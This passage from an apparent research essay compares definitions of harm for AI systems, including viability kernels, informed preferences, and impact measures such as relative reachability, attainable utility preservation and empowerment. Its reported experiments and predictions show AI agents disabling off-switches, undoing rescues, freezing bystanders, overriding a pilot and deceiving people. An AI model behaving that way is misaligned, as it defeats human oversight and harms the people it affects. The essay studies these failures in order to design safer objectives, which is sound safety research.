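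The rule becomes paternalistic when people need help to do something dangerous. Roughly 1% of people who try to climb Everest die. If a climber has forty years left to live, an attempt shortens her expected survival time by about five months. An AI that counted this as harm might refuse to help her plan the climb. If she then went anyway with a worse plan, its refusal would have made her death more likely.

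Surgeons remove kidneys from thousands of living donors each year. A donor almost always survives, but she takes a small risk and loses some of her margin of safety. Adding up survival times would justify the operation, because the recipient usually gains years, but it would equally justify taking the kidney by force. The donor's consent separates the two cases. Yet surgeons would refuse a mother who asked them to take her heart for her dying child, however well informed she was, so consent seems to make only some losses of viability acceptable.

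In an assisted death, a doctor supplies a drug to a patient who wants to die. If she has six months to live, she is already outside the ten-year kernel, so the drug does not push her out of it. If harm is measured by lost survival time, the drug takes up to six months from her. On a preference account, the drug generally does not harm her if her request is informed and stable. But anyone applying that account has to check whether her preference has adapted to her circumstances, for instance because nobody offered her good pain relief.

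### Adding habits and relationships

One repair would be to add essential variables for the parts of a life that viability leaves out, in line with the several "selves" that Barrett mentions. A habit can partly maintain itself. For example, practising the piano makes playing easier and more enjoyable, which leads to more practice. Friendships and a person's sense of who she is may work similarly. If these had kernels of their own, turning someone's friends against her could count as harm even if her life was never in danger.

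A smoking habit also maintains itself, and a doctor who helps someone quit pushes that habit out of its viability kernel. To avoid calling this harm, we could count only habits that are compatible with the body's survival. That rule excludes smoking but still includes a marriage in which a husband isolates his wife until she depends on him. The natural way to exclude the marriage is to ask whether she would want it to continue if she understood it clearly, but this relies on her informed preference.

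We rely on preferences to choose which variables count, but we don't always need them to measure those variables. A man with advanced dementia may become distressed and confused when a nursing home changes his daily routine, although he has no opinion about routines. In such cases, measuring the added variables reveals an effect that a record of his preferences would miss.

A sense of self is even harder to include. If its limits are narrow, every child leaves her viability kernel by growing up. Bob's conversion would then count as harm, but so would a religious conversion he sought himself. If the limits are wide, an AI can change someone a great deal without harming her.

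### Viability as a minimum

Another repair treats viability as a minimum that nobody may take away and lets preferences decide everything above it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) criticises AI safety research for providing a "floor without ceiling". A model can obey every prohibition and still do subtle harm over long use. Under this repair, preferences would supply the ceiling, although *Positive Alignment* also warns that people may prefer flattery to truth.

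The minimum cannot have absolute priority. Driving a few hundred miles to a concert carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. If any risk to survival outweighed every other preference, an AI could never help anyone get there. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people's preferences are an obvious guide.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm as a setback to a person's interests. He proposed a wider minimum made up of basic "welfare interests", which include continued life, health, emotional stability, freedom from absorbing pain, some money and some freedom from interference. Ulterior interests are a person's larger aims, such as writing a novel or raising a family. Feinberg held that a surplus of one welfare interest can rarely make up for a lack of another. The constraint set works the same way, since a perfect body temperature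 doesn't help someone who has no oxygen.

Torture and blindness set back a person's welfare interests even when they don't threaten her viability. But Feinberg thought welfare interests matter because people need them met to pursue almost any other aim. On that reasoning, staying alive matters to a hunger striker partly because it lets her fight for her cause. If she judges that dying would serve the cause better, much of the reason for protecting her life disappears. Feinberg also held that someone who freely consents to a setback is not wronged by it, even if it damages her interests.

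David Wiggins's 1985 essay "Claims of Need" defines need by looking across possible futures, much as Aubin defines the viability kernel. Roughly, a person needs something if she will be harmed without it in every realistic and morally acceptable future. The hiker needs water in a similar sense, because every course of action that keeps her alive includes drinking. However, Wiggins explains need in terms of harm, so using needs to define harm would be circular. A viability account could avoid this circularity by defining harm as loss of survival, but needs would then include water and not friendship.

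The capability approach, developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, fits viability best. It focuses on what people are able to do and be, rather than what they actually do. Sen contrasted someone who is fasting with someone who is starving because she has no food. Both are hungry, but only the person fasting could eat. The viability kernel makes the same distinction, and could serve as a precise account of the capability to stay alive.

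In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) acknowledges that her list of central capabilities includes things many women have not wanted. Her approach limits paternalism by guaranteeing each capability and leaving people free not to use it. She admits that this relies on an ideal of choice that many real lives do not match. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies the idea to AI, warning that an AI could act on someone's stated goal while gradually reducing their ability to change it.

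Under this version of the repair, an AI must not take away a person's ability to survive, but the person may choose not to use it. This allows for the hunger striker, who keeps her access to food. It also protects Nussbaum's malnourished women, who should have food available even if they have stopped asking for it. It doesn't resolve the case of assisted death, where another person supplies the drug, so people would need some way to waive the protection.

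An AI that can change what people want could then persuade them to waive it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning what each user wants, but notes that a model with this knowledge could also manipulate that user more effectively. One safeguard would be to accept a waiver only if the person made it without the AI's involvement and later confirmed it to someone independent. Many laws on assisted dying require repeated requests and a second doctor. The repaired definition gives sensible results in more cases than viability or preferences alone, but it now depends partly on preferences.

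### Can preferences come from viability?

A third repair would derive preferences from viability, so that the two could not conflict. The most developed attempt is active inference, a neuroscience theory developed mainly by Karl Friston. In this theory, organisms act to avoid surprising observations. The surprise of an outcome is −ln p, where p is the outcome's probability under the organism's model. Preferences are represented in the model as probabilities, so an animal that "expects" to be warm finds cold surprising and acts to get warm.

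Preference is linked to viability because an organism survives only by spending most of its time in states its body can tolerate. Organisms that survive must therefore behave as if they expected those states, which amounts to preferring them.

Suppose two women can stay at home or climb a mountain, with a 1% risk of death. Both of their models give death a probability of 0.01, so its surprise is 4.6. The first woman's model gives staying at home a probability of 0.80 and reaching the summit 0.19. The second woman's gives them the opposite values. For the first, the expected surprise is 0.22 at home and 1.69 on the mountain. For the second, it is 1.66 at home and 0.27 on the mountain. The first therefore stays at home and the second climbs. (The full theory also gives weight to uncertainty and learning, which this leaves out.)

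Viability can explain why both women give death a low probability, but it doesn't determine how they divide the other 99%, and one of them is a climber because of how she divides it. In most applications, researchers specify the model's preferred outcomes themselves. They could model a hunger striker by assigning a high probability to dying for her cause, and the same equations would then predict that she starves herself.

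What usually happens to someone is also a poor guide to what she prefers. A woman with twenty years of chronic pain is nearly always in pain but doesn't want to be. Friston's supporters can reply that evolution sets the most basic expectations. But evolution favours reproduction as well as survival, as the honeybee's sting shows, and people can reject what it favours. The drive function of Keramati and Gutkin has a similar limitation, because it takes its set points as given.

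A preference need not be about survival, even though evolution may well explain why creatures have preferences at all. A taste for sweetness, for example, is not a desire for calories. Someone who enjoys a diet drink gets what she wants, although the drink does not nourish her.

### Verdicts on the test cases

The table applies three accounts to the cases listed at the start. The viability column uses a ten-year kernel, with notes where survival time gives a different answer. The preference column uses informed preferences and counts events the person never discovers. The last column treats viability as a minimum that people can waive, with informed preferences above it. Harms that would have happened anyway and failures to help are difficult for all three accounts, because each requires a choice of what to compare the act with.

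| Case | Viability | Informed preferences | Viability as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a healthy person | Harm: she leaves the kernel | Harm: it frustrates most of what she wanted | Harm: she loses the minimum |
| Euthanasia for a dying patient who asks for it | No harm by the kernel, because she has already left it; some harm by survival time | No harm: she wants to die | No harm, if her waiver is valid |
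| A broken arm that heals | No harm: he loses no survival time | Harm: he wanted to avoid the pain and the lost weeks | Harm: it frustrates his preferences |
| Lung disease controlled for forty years | No harm by the kernel; harm by survival time if it shortens his life | Harm: he wants to breathe easily | Harm: it frustrates his preferences |
| Surgery to remove a tumour | No harm: it keeps her in the kernel | No harm: she chose it | No harm on either ground |
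| A betrayal he never discovers | No harm: his survival does not depend on it | Harm: he wanted a loyal friend | Harm: it frustrates his preferences |
| A manipulated desire | No harm, unless the product is dangerous | No harm, if she still wants the product after learning how the system persuaded her | The same as for preferences, unless the product is dangerous |
| Shooting a man who has already taken a fatal poison | No harm by the kernel; a small harm by survival time | A small harm, if he wanted the time he had left | A small harm, for the same reason |
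| A bystander who keeps the cure | Harm only if his help counts as one of her options | Harm only if the default is that he gives it to her | Harm only if the minimum includes a right to his help |

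## Comparison with AI impact measures

An AI has to learn people's preferences before it can respect them. AI safety researchers have also looked for penalties that an AI can calculate without knowing what anyone wants. An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an AI from changing the world more than its task requires. If the task is to carry a box across a room, the penalty should keep the AI from breaking a vase on the way, even though nobody mentioned the vase.

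Most of these measures count options, as viability theory does. They differ in whose options they count and which options they treat as worth keeping.

### Counting the states an AI can still reach

An older penalty asked only whether the AI could get back to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that this makes breaking one vase as bad as breaking a hundred. They look at every state instead. At each step, the AI receives

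r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for its task, β sets the strength of the penalty, and d measures how far the current state s has departed from a baseline state s′. Relative reachability is one way to define d:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all |S| states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the AI is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, R usually falls as the number of steps needed to reach x grows. If time doesn't matter and nothing is random, R is 1 for every state the AI can ever reach. The penalty is then the share of states that the AI could have reached from the baseline but cannot reach now.

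In their Box test, a box blocks the AI's way to a goal. The AI can take the quickest route by wedging the box in a corner for good, or a slightly longer one by pushing it somewhere it can be moved again. The AI cannot restore the exact starting state after either push, so the older penalty is the same for both. The AI wedged the box under that penalty and took the longer route under relative reachability.

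We can apply the same formula to the forager's own options. On cell 3 with energy 4, the forager can reach 14 living states, including its present one. With energy 3 it can reach 11, and with energy 2 only 4. A theft of 1 unit therefore removes 3 of the 14 states, and a theft of 2 removes 10. Only the larger theft takes the forager out of its kernel, so counting states shows a loss of margin from the smaller theft that kernel membership does not.

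It also counts states that are not worth reaching. One of the 3 states lost to the smaller theft is cell 4 with energy 3, from which the forager could never get back to the food. All 4 states left after the larger theft are terminal. If we count only reachable states inside the kernel, the total is 8 with no theft, 6 after the smaller theft and 0 after the larger one. This hybrid count falls after either theft and is zero only when the forager is doomed.

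### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline state s′ matters as much as the formula. In the Sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person while the AI walks to its goal. If the baseline is the starting state, relative reachability penalises the AI once the person has eaten, because nobody can restore the dish. The AI therefore takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. If the person were starving, the penalty would have led the AI to push them out of the viability kernel.

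One remedy is to compare the current state with the state that would have resulted if the AI had done nothing from the start. This fixes the problem in the Sushi test but causes another, called offsetting. In another test, the AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the AI had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under some versions of the penalty, the AI collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. An AI rewarded for pulling a drowning man out of a river could have the same reason to push him back in.

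Krakovna and colleagues preferred a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. To catch delayed effects, they also simulated what would follow if the AI did nothing afterwards. Relative reachability with this baseline passed all three tests.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues described a case where the stepwise baseline fails. An AI opens the door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the AI closes the door behind it. The AI receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the AI has no further reason to close the door. They therefore recommended comparing with inaction from the start, although their new tests did not include the rescued vase.

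Doing nothing can be harmful. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless compared with doing nothing. Causal definitions of harm have the same difficulty in choosing a default.

### Rewarding the AI for keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper also gives a reason for caring about reachable states, which is that people may want the AI to do something else later. It adds a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

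β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability of task i, and Vᵢ(s) is higher the sooner the AI could complete that task from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and a small constant before then. In the experiments, each future task was to reach a randomly chosen state.

In this form, the reward gives the AI a reason to take food from people, since food they eat can't be used for later tasks. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second AI that has done nothing so far, and give credit for a task only once both AIs could have finished it. In a world without chance, Vᵢ becomes γ^max(N, N′), where γ is a discount factor and N and N′ are the numbers of steps the two AIs need. The AI then gains nothing by preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this change removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance. In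 those worlds, it also gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

The AI interfered with the sushi in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an AI with no penalty left both boxes stuck, and so did one with the older reversibility penalty. The future-task reward prevented this completely when the researchers computed it exactly. Exact computation ran out of memory with three boxes, and a neural-network approximation left about one box stuck on average.

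### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which are extra goals that the AI does not pursue but should remain able to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most it could collect of reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

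The AI maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty, after dividing the penalty by a scaling factor. The penalty uses absolute values, so gains in ability count as well as losses. If only losses counted, an AI could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on increases the reward it can collect.

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random and tested the method in five small grid environments, where the AI had to avoid wedging a crate, colliding with a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing a rescue, and interfering with a process already under way. The full method passed all five tests, whereas an AI with no penalty failed three. Relative reachability failed two, but they expected it to pass if it used their baseline and absolute differences. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single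 random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects.

A simpler version that did not use a model of the world to look ahead disabled its off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the AI stays on, with each step's reward worth 99.6% of the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the AI could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1 point, although the AI would lose 250 points if it were switched off. Comparing the results several steps ahead fixes this.

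*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) listed three limitations of the original method. The method requires computing the best possible result for every auxiliary reward, has no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and gives no guarantee about how often the AI will violate that level.

### The AI's options and its victim's

Attainable utility preservation kept the AI from colliding with a person, but it can protect people only if harming them changes what the AI itself could achieve. Suppose an AI steals 2 units of energy from the forager, and the AI's auxiliary rewards depend only on its own position and battery. If it uses the stolen energy for something other than charging its battery, every Qᵢ stays the same, so the penalty is zero even though the forager dies two steps later.

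Random rewards that depend on the whole state of the world would probably register this theft, because the forager's energy is part of that state, but they could register a gift of 2 units just as strongly. An AI that fed a starving forager might receive as large a penalty as one that robbed a healthy forager.

Relative reachability has a related problem because it gives every state the same weight. Suppose a world contains the forager, which has 20 living states and 1 dead one, and a box that can stand on any of 25 squares. The AI can bring about all 525 combinations. If it kills the forager, it can no longer reach 500 of them, for a penalty of 0.952. If it wedges the box permanently in a corner, it can no longer reach 504, for a penalty of 0.960. The measure therefore penalizes wedging the box slightly more than killing the forager. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more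 weight, perhaps using human feedback, but that would reintroduce preferences.

### Giving weight to other agents

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make the AI's reward depend on how well others can do after it has finished. Several versions of their reward also encourage helping. The version closest to a rule against harm gives the AI, when its task ends,

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)).

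V(s) is one possible estimate of how well others could do starting from state s, and P(V) is the probability that this estimate is right. The AI starts in s₀ and finishes in s′. Because of the "min", the AI loses reward for leaving others worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight its own interests and theirs.

In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box, and both needed the only key. The rule was simpler here: the first agent also received α₂ times the second agent's reward. When α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key, scoring −24 while the second scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so the first returned it once α₂ exceeded 1/90. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent waited and let the second use the key first.

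If we use the forager's survival time, T*, as V, the formula penalises exactly the loss of survival time, which is 98 steps for the theft of 2 units and zero for the theft of 1. The AI can still trade this harm for reward. If α₂ is 0.01 and we ignore discounting, the penalty for the larger theft is 0.98 points, so the AI would steal the 2 units for any reward above that.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that an AI might do some harm and then enough good to make up for it, or avoid finishing its task so that the penalty is never applied. They also leave open where realistic estimates of V would come from and how to compare agents whose rewards have different scales. Survival time provides a common scale, but on that scale the survival of a hundred hares can count for more than the survival of a lynx.

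### Empowerment

Empowerment, the influence an agent's actions can have on its own future states, avoids the need to estimate how well someone is doing. Its formula is

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s),

where A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state after the last one, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If nothing is random, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about in T steps.

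After three steps, a forager that starts on cell 3 with energy 4 can be in any of five states, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If it starts with energy 3, it will be either on the food or dead, which gives 1 bit if we count death as one outcome. With energy 2 it will be dead whatever it does, which gives 0 bits.

These values depend on T. With one step, the forager has three possible outcomes at each of these energy levels, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits and neither theft changes it. With seven steps, its empowerment is 3 bits in every state in the kernel and 0 in every state outside the kernel, if we ignore old age. Over a long enough period, judging thefts by empowerment therefore gives the same verdicts as judging them by the kernel. This holds only if the forager can move freely once it reaches the food.

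Two situations can offer the same number of options but different kinds of options. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Empowerment could stay the same even though the sushi is gone.

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. They combined the human's empowerment, the robot's empowerment, and the human's influence over the robot. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues described such earlier work as conceptual and tested a simpler version with real users. They added the human's empowerment, multiplied by a constant, to the AI's ordinary reward.

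In their simulations, heavy blocks surrounded a person whom the AI could free by moving them. An AI that tried to infer the person's goal succeeded every time if it had two candidate goals and one was correct. If it considered every square a possible goal, it succeeded in 50% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the actual goal. An AI that maximised empowerment always succeeded but took longer. It averaged 4.8 steps, compared with 2.57 for the AI that had two candidate goals.

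Twenty people then tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot. Adding a rough substitute for empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. But when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept the craft stable but prevented the person from landing it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

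An AI that empowers its user may take options away from other people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, compare a bystander's empowerment when a trained assistant is helping someone else with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acts at random. They use the actual mutual information between actions and future states, not the maximum possible. If E is the bystander's empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting less, the loss is

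E(random assistant) − E(trained assistant).

The experiment used 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, in four groups of 100 that differed in the assistant's abilities. In each group, it compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
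| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The percentages are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment. An assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander to keep him out of the user's way. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze him, probably because it already expected him to move about.

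In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left him there. This counts as disempowerment only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed him. If the comparison were with having no assistant, leaving him there would count as a failure to help instead.

Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward, and it is not obvious how to weight the two people. Nobody could die in these environments, so the results show how people lose influence, not how they lose viability.

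### Human power as an objective

Two recent papers make everyone's power the AI's main objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power by the range of goals a person could achieve, whatever her actual goals are. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive similar formulas from a list of axioms. A person's power in the later version is

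I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is her probability of reaching goal g, discounted for delay. They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth 0.

To combine people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. If ξ is 1, no gain to another person who has 1 bit can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. If ξ is 3, no gains to seven such people can. With enough people, however, the AI may still take away someone's last choice. A further formula combines P over time and over uncertain futures.

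In a grid experiment from the 2025 paper, a locked door blocked a person's way and the AI did not know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step aside. The other predictions come from simplified models. For example, if a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the AI would ask her to confirm each command once. It would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because that would permanently end its help. It might also deceive people about one another if false beliefs helped them achieve more.

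If we ignore delay and count death as a possible goal, the formula for I gives a forager that can reliably reach any reachable state 3.91 bits at energy 4, 3.58 at energy 3 and 2.32 at energy 2. The axioms require every state, including death, to belong to some possible goal. The doomed forager therefore keeps more than half its power for the moment, though the formula for long-term power also accounts for its death.

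The 2026 formula can also assign power to an agent that controls nothing. Suppose an AI keeps the forager fed while carrying it along a fixed route through eight states. The forager reaches all eight, so with little discounting it has about 3 bits of power. Its empowerment is zero because its actions make no difference. In the 2025 version, the designer can choose to count only final outcomes as goals, in which case the forager's power is also zero.

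### Boundaries

Boundaries offer a way to protect an agent without counting its options. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch divides the state of the world into four parts. The viscera are the inside of a living system. The passive boundary consists of the features the environment mainly controls, such as what reaches the senses. The active boundary consists of the features the viscera mainly control, such as movements. Everything else is the environment.

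Infiltration is influence that enters a system without going through its passive boundary. Critch defines it as mutual information, the number of bits that the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next viscera and active boundary when the system's present state is already known. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and jerks a woman's arm up if it lands heads. Nothing in her state predicts the toss, so infiltration is 1 bit. If she instead sees the coin and decides to raise her arm, infiltration is zero, because the information came in through her eyes.

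Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that preserve it as a decision-maker. A decision rule predicts the system's next viscera and actions from its present viscera and boundary. The system survives as long as the rule still describes it well, which requires that its own choices not make the rule inaccurate and that its surroundings be hospitable enough.

This last condition brings Critch's account close to the viability account. Emptying the hiker's bottle causes no infiltration, but it makes her surroundings fatal. The accounts still differ because Critch's decision rule describes what the system actually does, while the viability kernel depends on what the system could do.

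Davidad hopes to formalise his injunctions against harm using mathematics he credits to Critch. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* reports that, at his most ambitious, he would also like to forbid excluding humans from cooperation. Some boundary crossings should be allowed, as in Critch's example of two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA, each following its own decision rule. Davidad would like a general account of such "boundary protocols", which would also cover consent to surgery, but he does not yet see how to work out the mathematical details.

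One objection to a rule against crossing boundaries is that cancer arises inside the boundary. A copying error in one of a woman's own cells can start a tumour and shorten her life by decades without any infiltration. The rule would give an AI no reason to look for the tumour. The loss shows up in the viability kernel whether its cause is inside or outside her body, but an AI with only a rule against pushing people out of the kernel would have no reason to look either.

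Another objection is that a boundary may not follow a thing that moves. Critch describes a boundary as an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that each side affects the other only through them. If those variables describe fixed places, a moving thing leaves them behind. A glider in the Game of Life, for example, has completely left its original three-by-three block after 12 steps. Critch's variables need not correspond to regions of space, so a boundary could in principle move with the person inside it, but this would first require a way to identify the same person from one moment to the next.

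### Alive but powerless

Suppose an AI carries the forager from cell 3 to the food at the start of its life and locks it in. The forager eats at every step and lives to step 100. The table compares it with free foragers on cell 3. The rows for reachable states and empowerment exclude old age.

| | Free, energy 4 | Free, energy 3 | Free, energy 2 | Caged on the food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the viability kernel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
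| Survival time, T* | 100 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Living states it can reach | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| States in the kernel it can reach | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-step empowerment, in bits | 2.32 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cage does no harm under the viability definition. An AI meant to keep the forager viable would even have a reason to build it, since a free forager might wander off and starve. Using survival time in the formula from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues comes closest to measuring loss of viability, but it doesn't penalise the cage either. Empowerment over a long period also separates viable foragers from doomed ones while they are free, but it falls to zero in the cage, so it cannot distinguish life in the cage from imminent death, and counting reachable living states makes the cage look worse.

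Relative reachability, the future-task reward and attainable utility preservation can all protect vases and boxes, which are not agents. This can help people indirectly, since an AI that avoids irreversible changes might leave a spring alone without knowing that a hiker depends on it. But these measures concern the AI's own abilities. Relative reachability without discounting would therefore not penalize the AI for locking the forager in a cage, as long as the AI could still release the forager and restore its other options.

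An impact measure that compares outcomes with the starting state, or that rewards the ability to do future tasks without a baseline, can give an AI a reason to confine people. Someone in a cell cannot eat the sushi or break the vase, so more states stay within the AI's reach. An AI forbidden to push people out of their viability kernels or to sharply reduce their empowerment could not commit the fatal theft or build the cage, but it could still let a dentist pull a tooth without an anaesthetic.

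## Estimating kernels and building agents that respect them

An AI can follow a rule against pushing people out of their viability kernels only if it can estimate where those kernels are. To foresee the harm in emptying the hiker's bottle, it would need to know, in the terms of viability theory, her state (how much water she has left), her limits (how much water loss would kill her), the dynamics (how fast she loses water in the heat), her controls (how fast she can walk) and her knowledge (whether she knows where the spring is).

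An error in any of them can reverse the verdict. With an empty bottle she can walk for six hours, and at the speed the AI assumes, the spring is seven hours away. If she walks 20% faster than that, she gets there in five hours and fifty minutes, so the theft does not take her out of the kernel.

Engineers usually know these facts about the machines they build, and most methods for estimating kernels come from engineering.

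### Why grids run out of room

Saint-Pierre's algorithm works through a list of states, and every added variable multiplies the length of that list. In one of their tests, Tabbara and colleagues used three variables, with 120 values each, to describe a car steering around an obstacle. A laptop finished a calculation on that grid in under three seconds. The table shows how much memory the same resolution would require with more variables, if the computer stored only one bit per cell to record whether the cell is in the kernel.

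| Variables | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 million | 0.2 megabytes |
| 5 | 25 billion | 3.1 gigabytes |
| 6 | 3 trillion | 373 gigabytes |
| 10 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 77 billion gigabytes |

The requirement is actually much larger, because the algorithm also needs data on where each cell leads. A coarser grid helps only up to a point, since 40 variables give about a trillion states even if each variable is just "high" or "low".

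Tabbara and colleagues save memory by splitting only the cells they have not yet classified. With two to four variables, they classified between 88.0% and 97.7% of the state space. With five variables, describing a bicycle's position, heading, speed and steering angle, they had classified 11.5% when the laptop's 18 gigabytes of memory ran out. A patient's temperature, blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood sugar and blood acidity already make five variables, and including a tumour or a bottle of water would require more.

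### Errors in a known direction

One advantage of the same method over an ordinary grid calculation is that its errors have a known direction. For each cell and each action, it works out where the centre of the cell goes in one step, then draws a box around that point large enough to contain the destinations of all other states in the cell. This requires a known limit on how far apart neighbouring states can move in one step. The box usually touches several cells, so one calculation assumes that the system always lands in the worst of them, and another assumes the best. Every state in the original cell is viable if the system stays safe even in the worst case, and none is viable if it fails even in the best case.

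When the car had to avoid the obstacle forever, this method proved 56% of the cells viable and 27% doomed, and left 17% undecided. Tabbara and colleagues then simulated the car for 1,000 steps from one random state in each of the 973,616 cells they had proved viable. The car did not fail in any of these simulations.

One safe plan is enough to prove that a cell is viable, even if the list of actions is incomplete, but a proof that a cell is doomed has to account for every available action. To show that the hiker is doomed, an AI would have to rule out everything she might do, including things its designers never thought of.

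This affects the safer rule suggested for grid errors, which flags any act that takes an agent from a state not proved hopeless to a state not proved viable. Hardly anyone can be proved hopeless, so in practice the AI would have to prove that each person it affects is still viable after it acts.

### How large a penalty must be

If the state space is too large for a grid, designers can instead train a system by reward and subtract a penalty whenever it fails. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out how large the penalty must be for the system to avoid failure whenever it can and, within that limit, do its task as well as possible. They proved that a finite penalty is enough if there is an upper limit on how long a system can delay a failure it can no longer avoid. Any larger penalty also works.

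One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, five units of time away. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls, and the penalty comes when it hits the floor. Suppose the system discounts later rewards so that a point one unit of time from now counts for 37% as much as a point now. The smallest penalty that keeps the robot on the shelf is then

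p = (2 − e⁻⁵) · eᵀ − 1,

where T is how long the fall takes. The penalty is 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, 295 if it takes 5, and about 43,900 if it takes 10. It grows exponentially because the system discounts a penalty that comes later.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task's rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it falls too low or drifts too high. When the satellite earned a point only for holding still at the right height, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned a point for being near that height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect points on its way to failure. When it instead lost points for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty had to be 136.

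Harm can precede failure by decades. Suppose an AI discounts by 1% a day and receives its penalty when a victim dies. If it exposes someone to asbestos that kills him thirty years later, discounting divides the penalty by roughly 10⁴⁸. Massiani and colleagues advise that when one doomed state leads to another, designers should penalise the earlier one. This is a practical reason to date harm to the exit from the kernel, as the viability definition does, but a designer can put the penalty there only if she knows where the kernel's boundary is.

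Penalties are also a poor way to allow a small risk. In another of their examples, a system can stay safe or make a move that earns a reward and ends in failure, and the designer allows that move at most 10% of the time. The best policy always makes the move if the penalty is below 10 and never makes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability scores the same, so the penalty still doesn't limit the system to 10%. An AI that should help people drive to concerts but not take larger risks with their lives would need an explicit limit on risk as well as a penalty.

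These proofs assume that the system can set the value of each state independently. Neural networks don't meet this assumption, because adjusting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

### Learning the edge by crossing it

Heim and colleagues' algorithm can learn their proposed measure of safety, the count of safe actions, without a model of the system. It tries actions and records the results. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then uses the results of similar actions to estimate how safe each untried action is and how uncertain that estimate is. Among the actions that look safe on a cautious estimate, the algorithm picks the one whose safety is most uncertain. If no action looks safe enough, it picks the one most likely to be safe.

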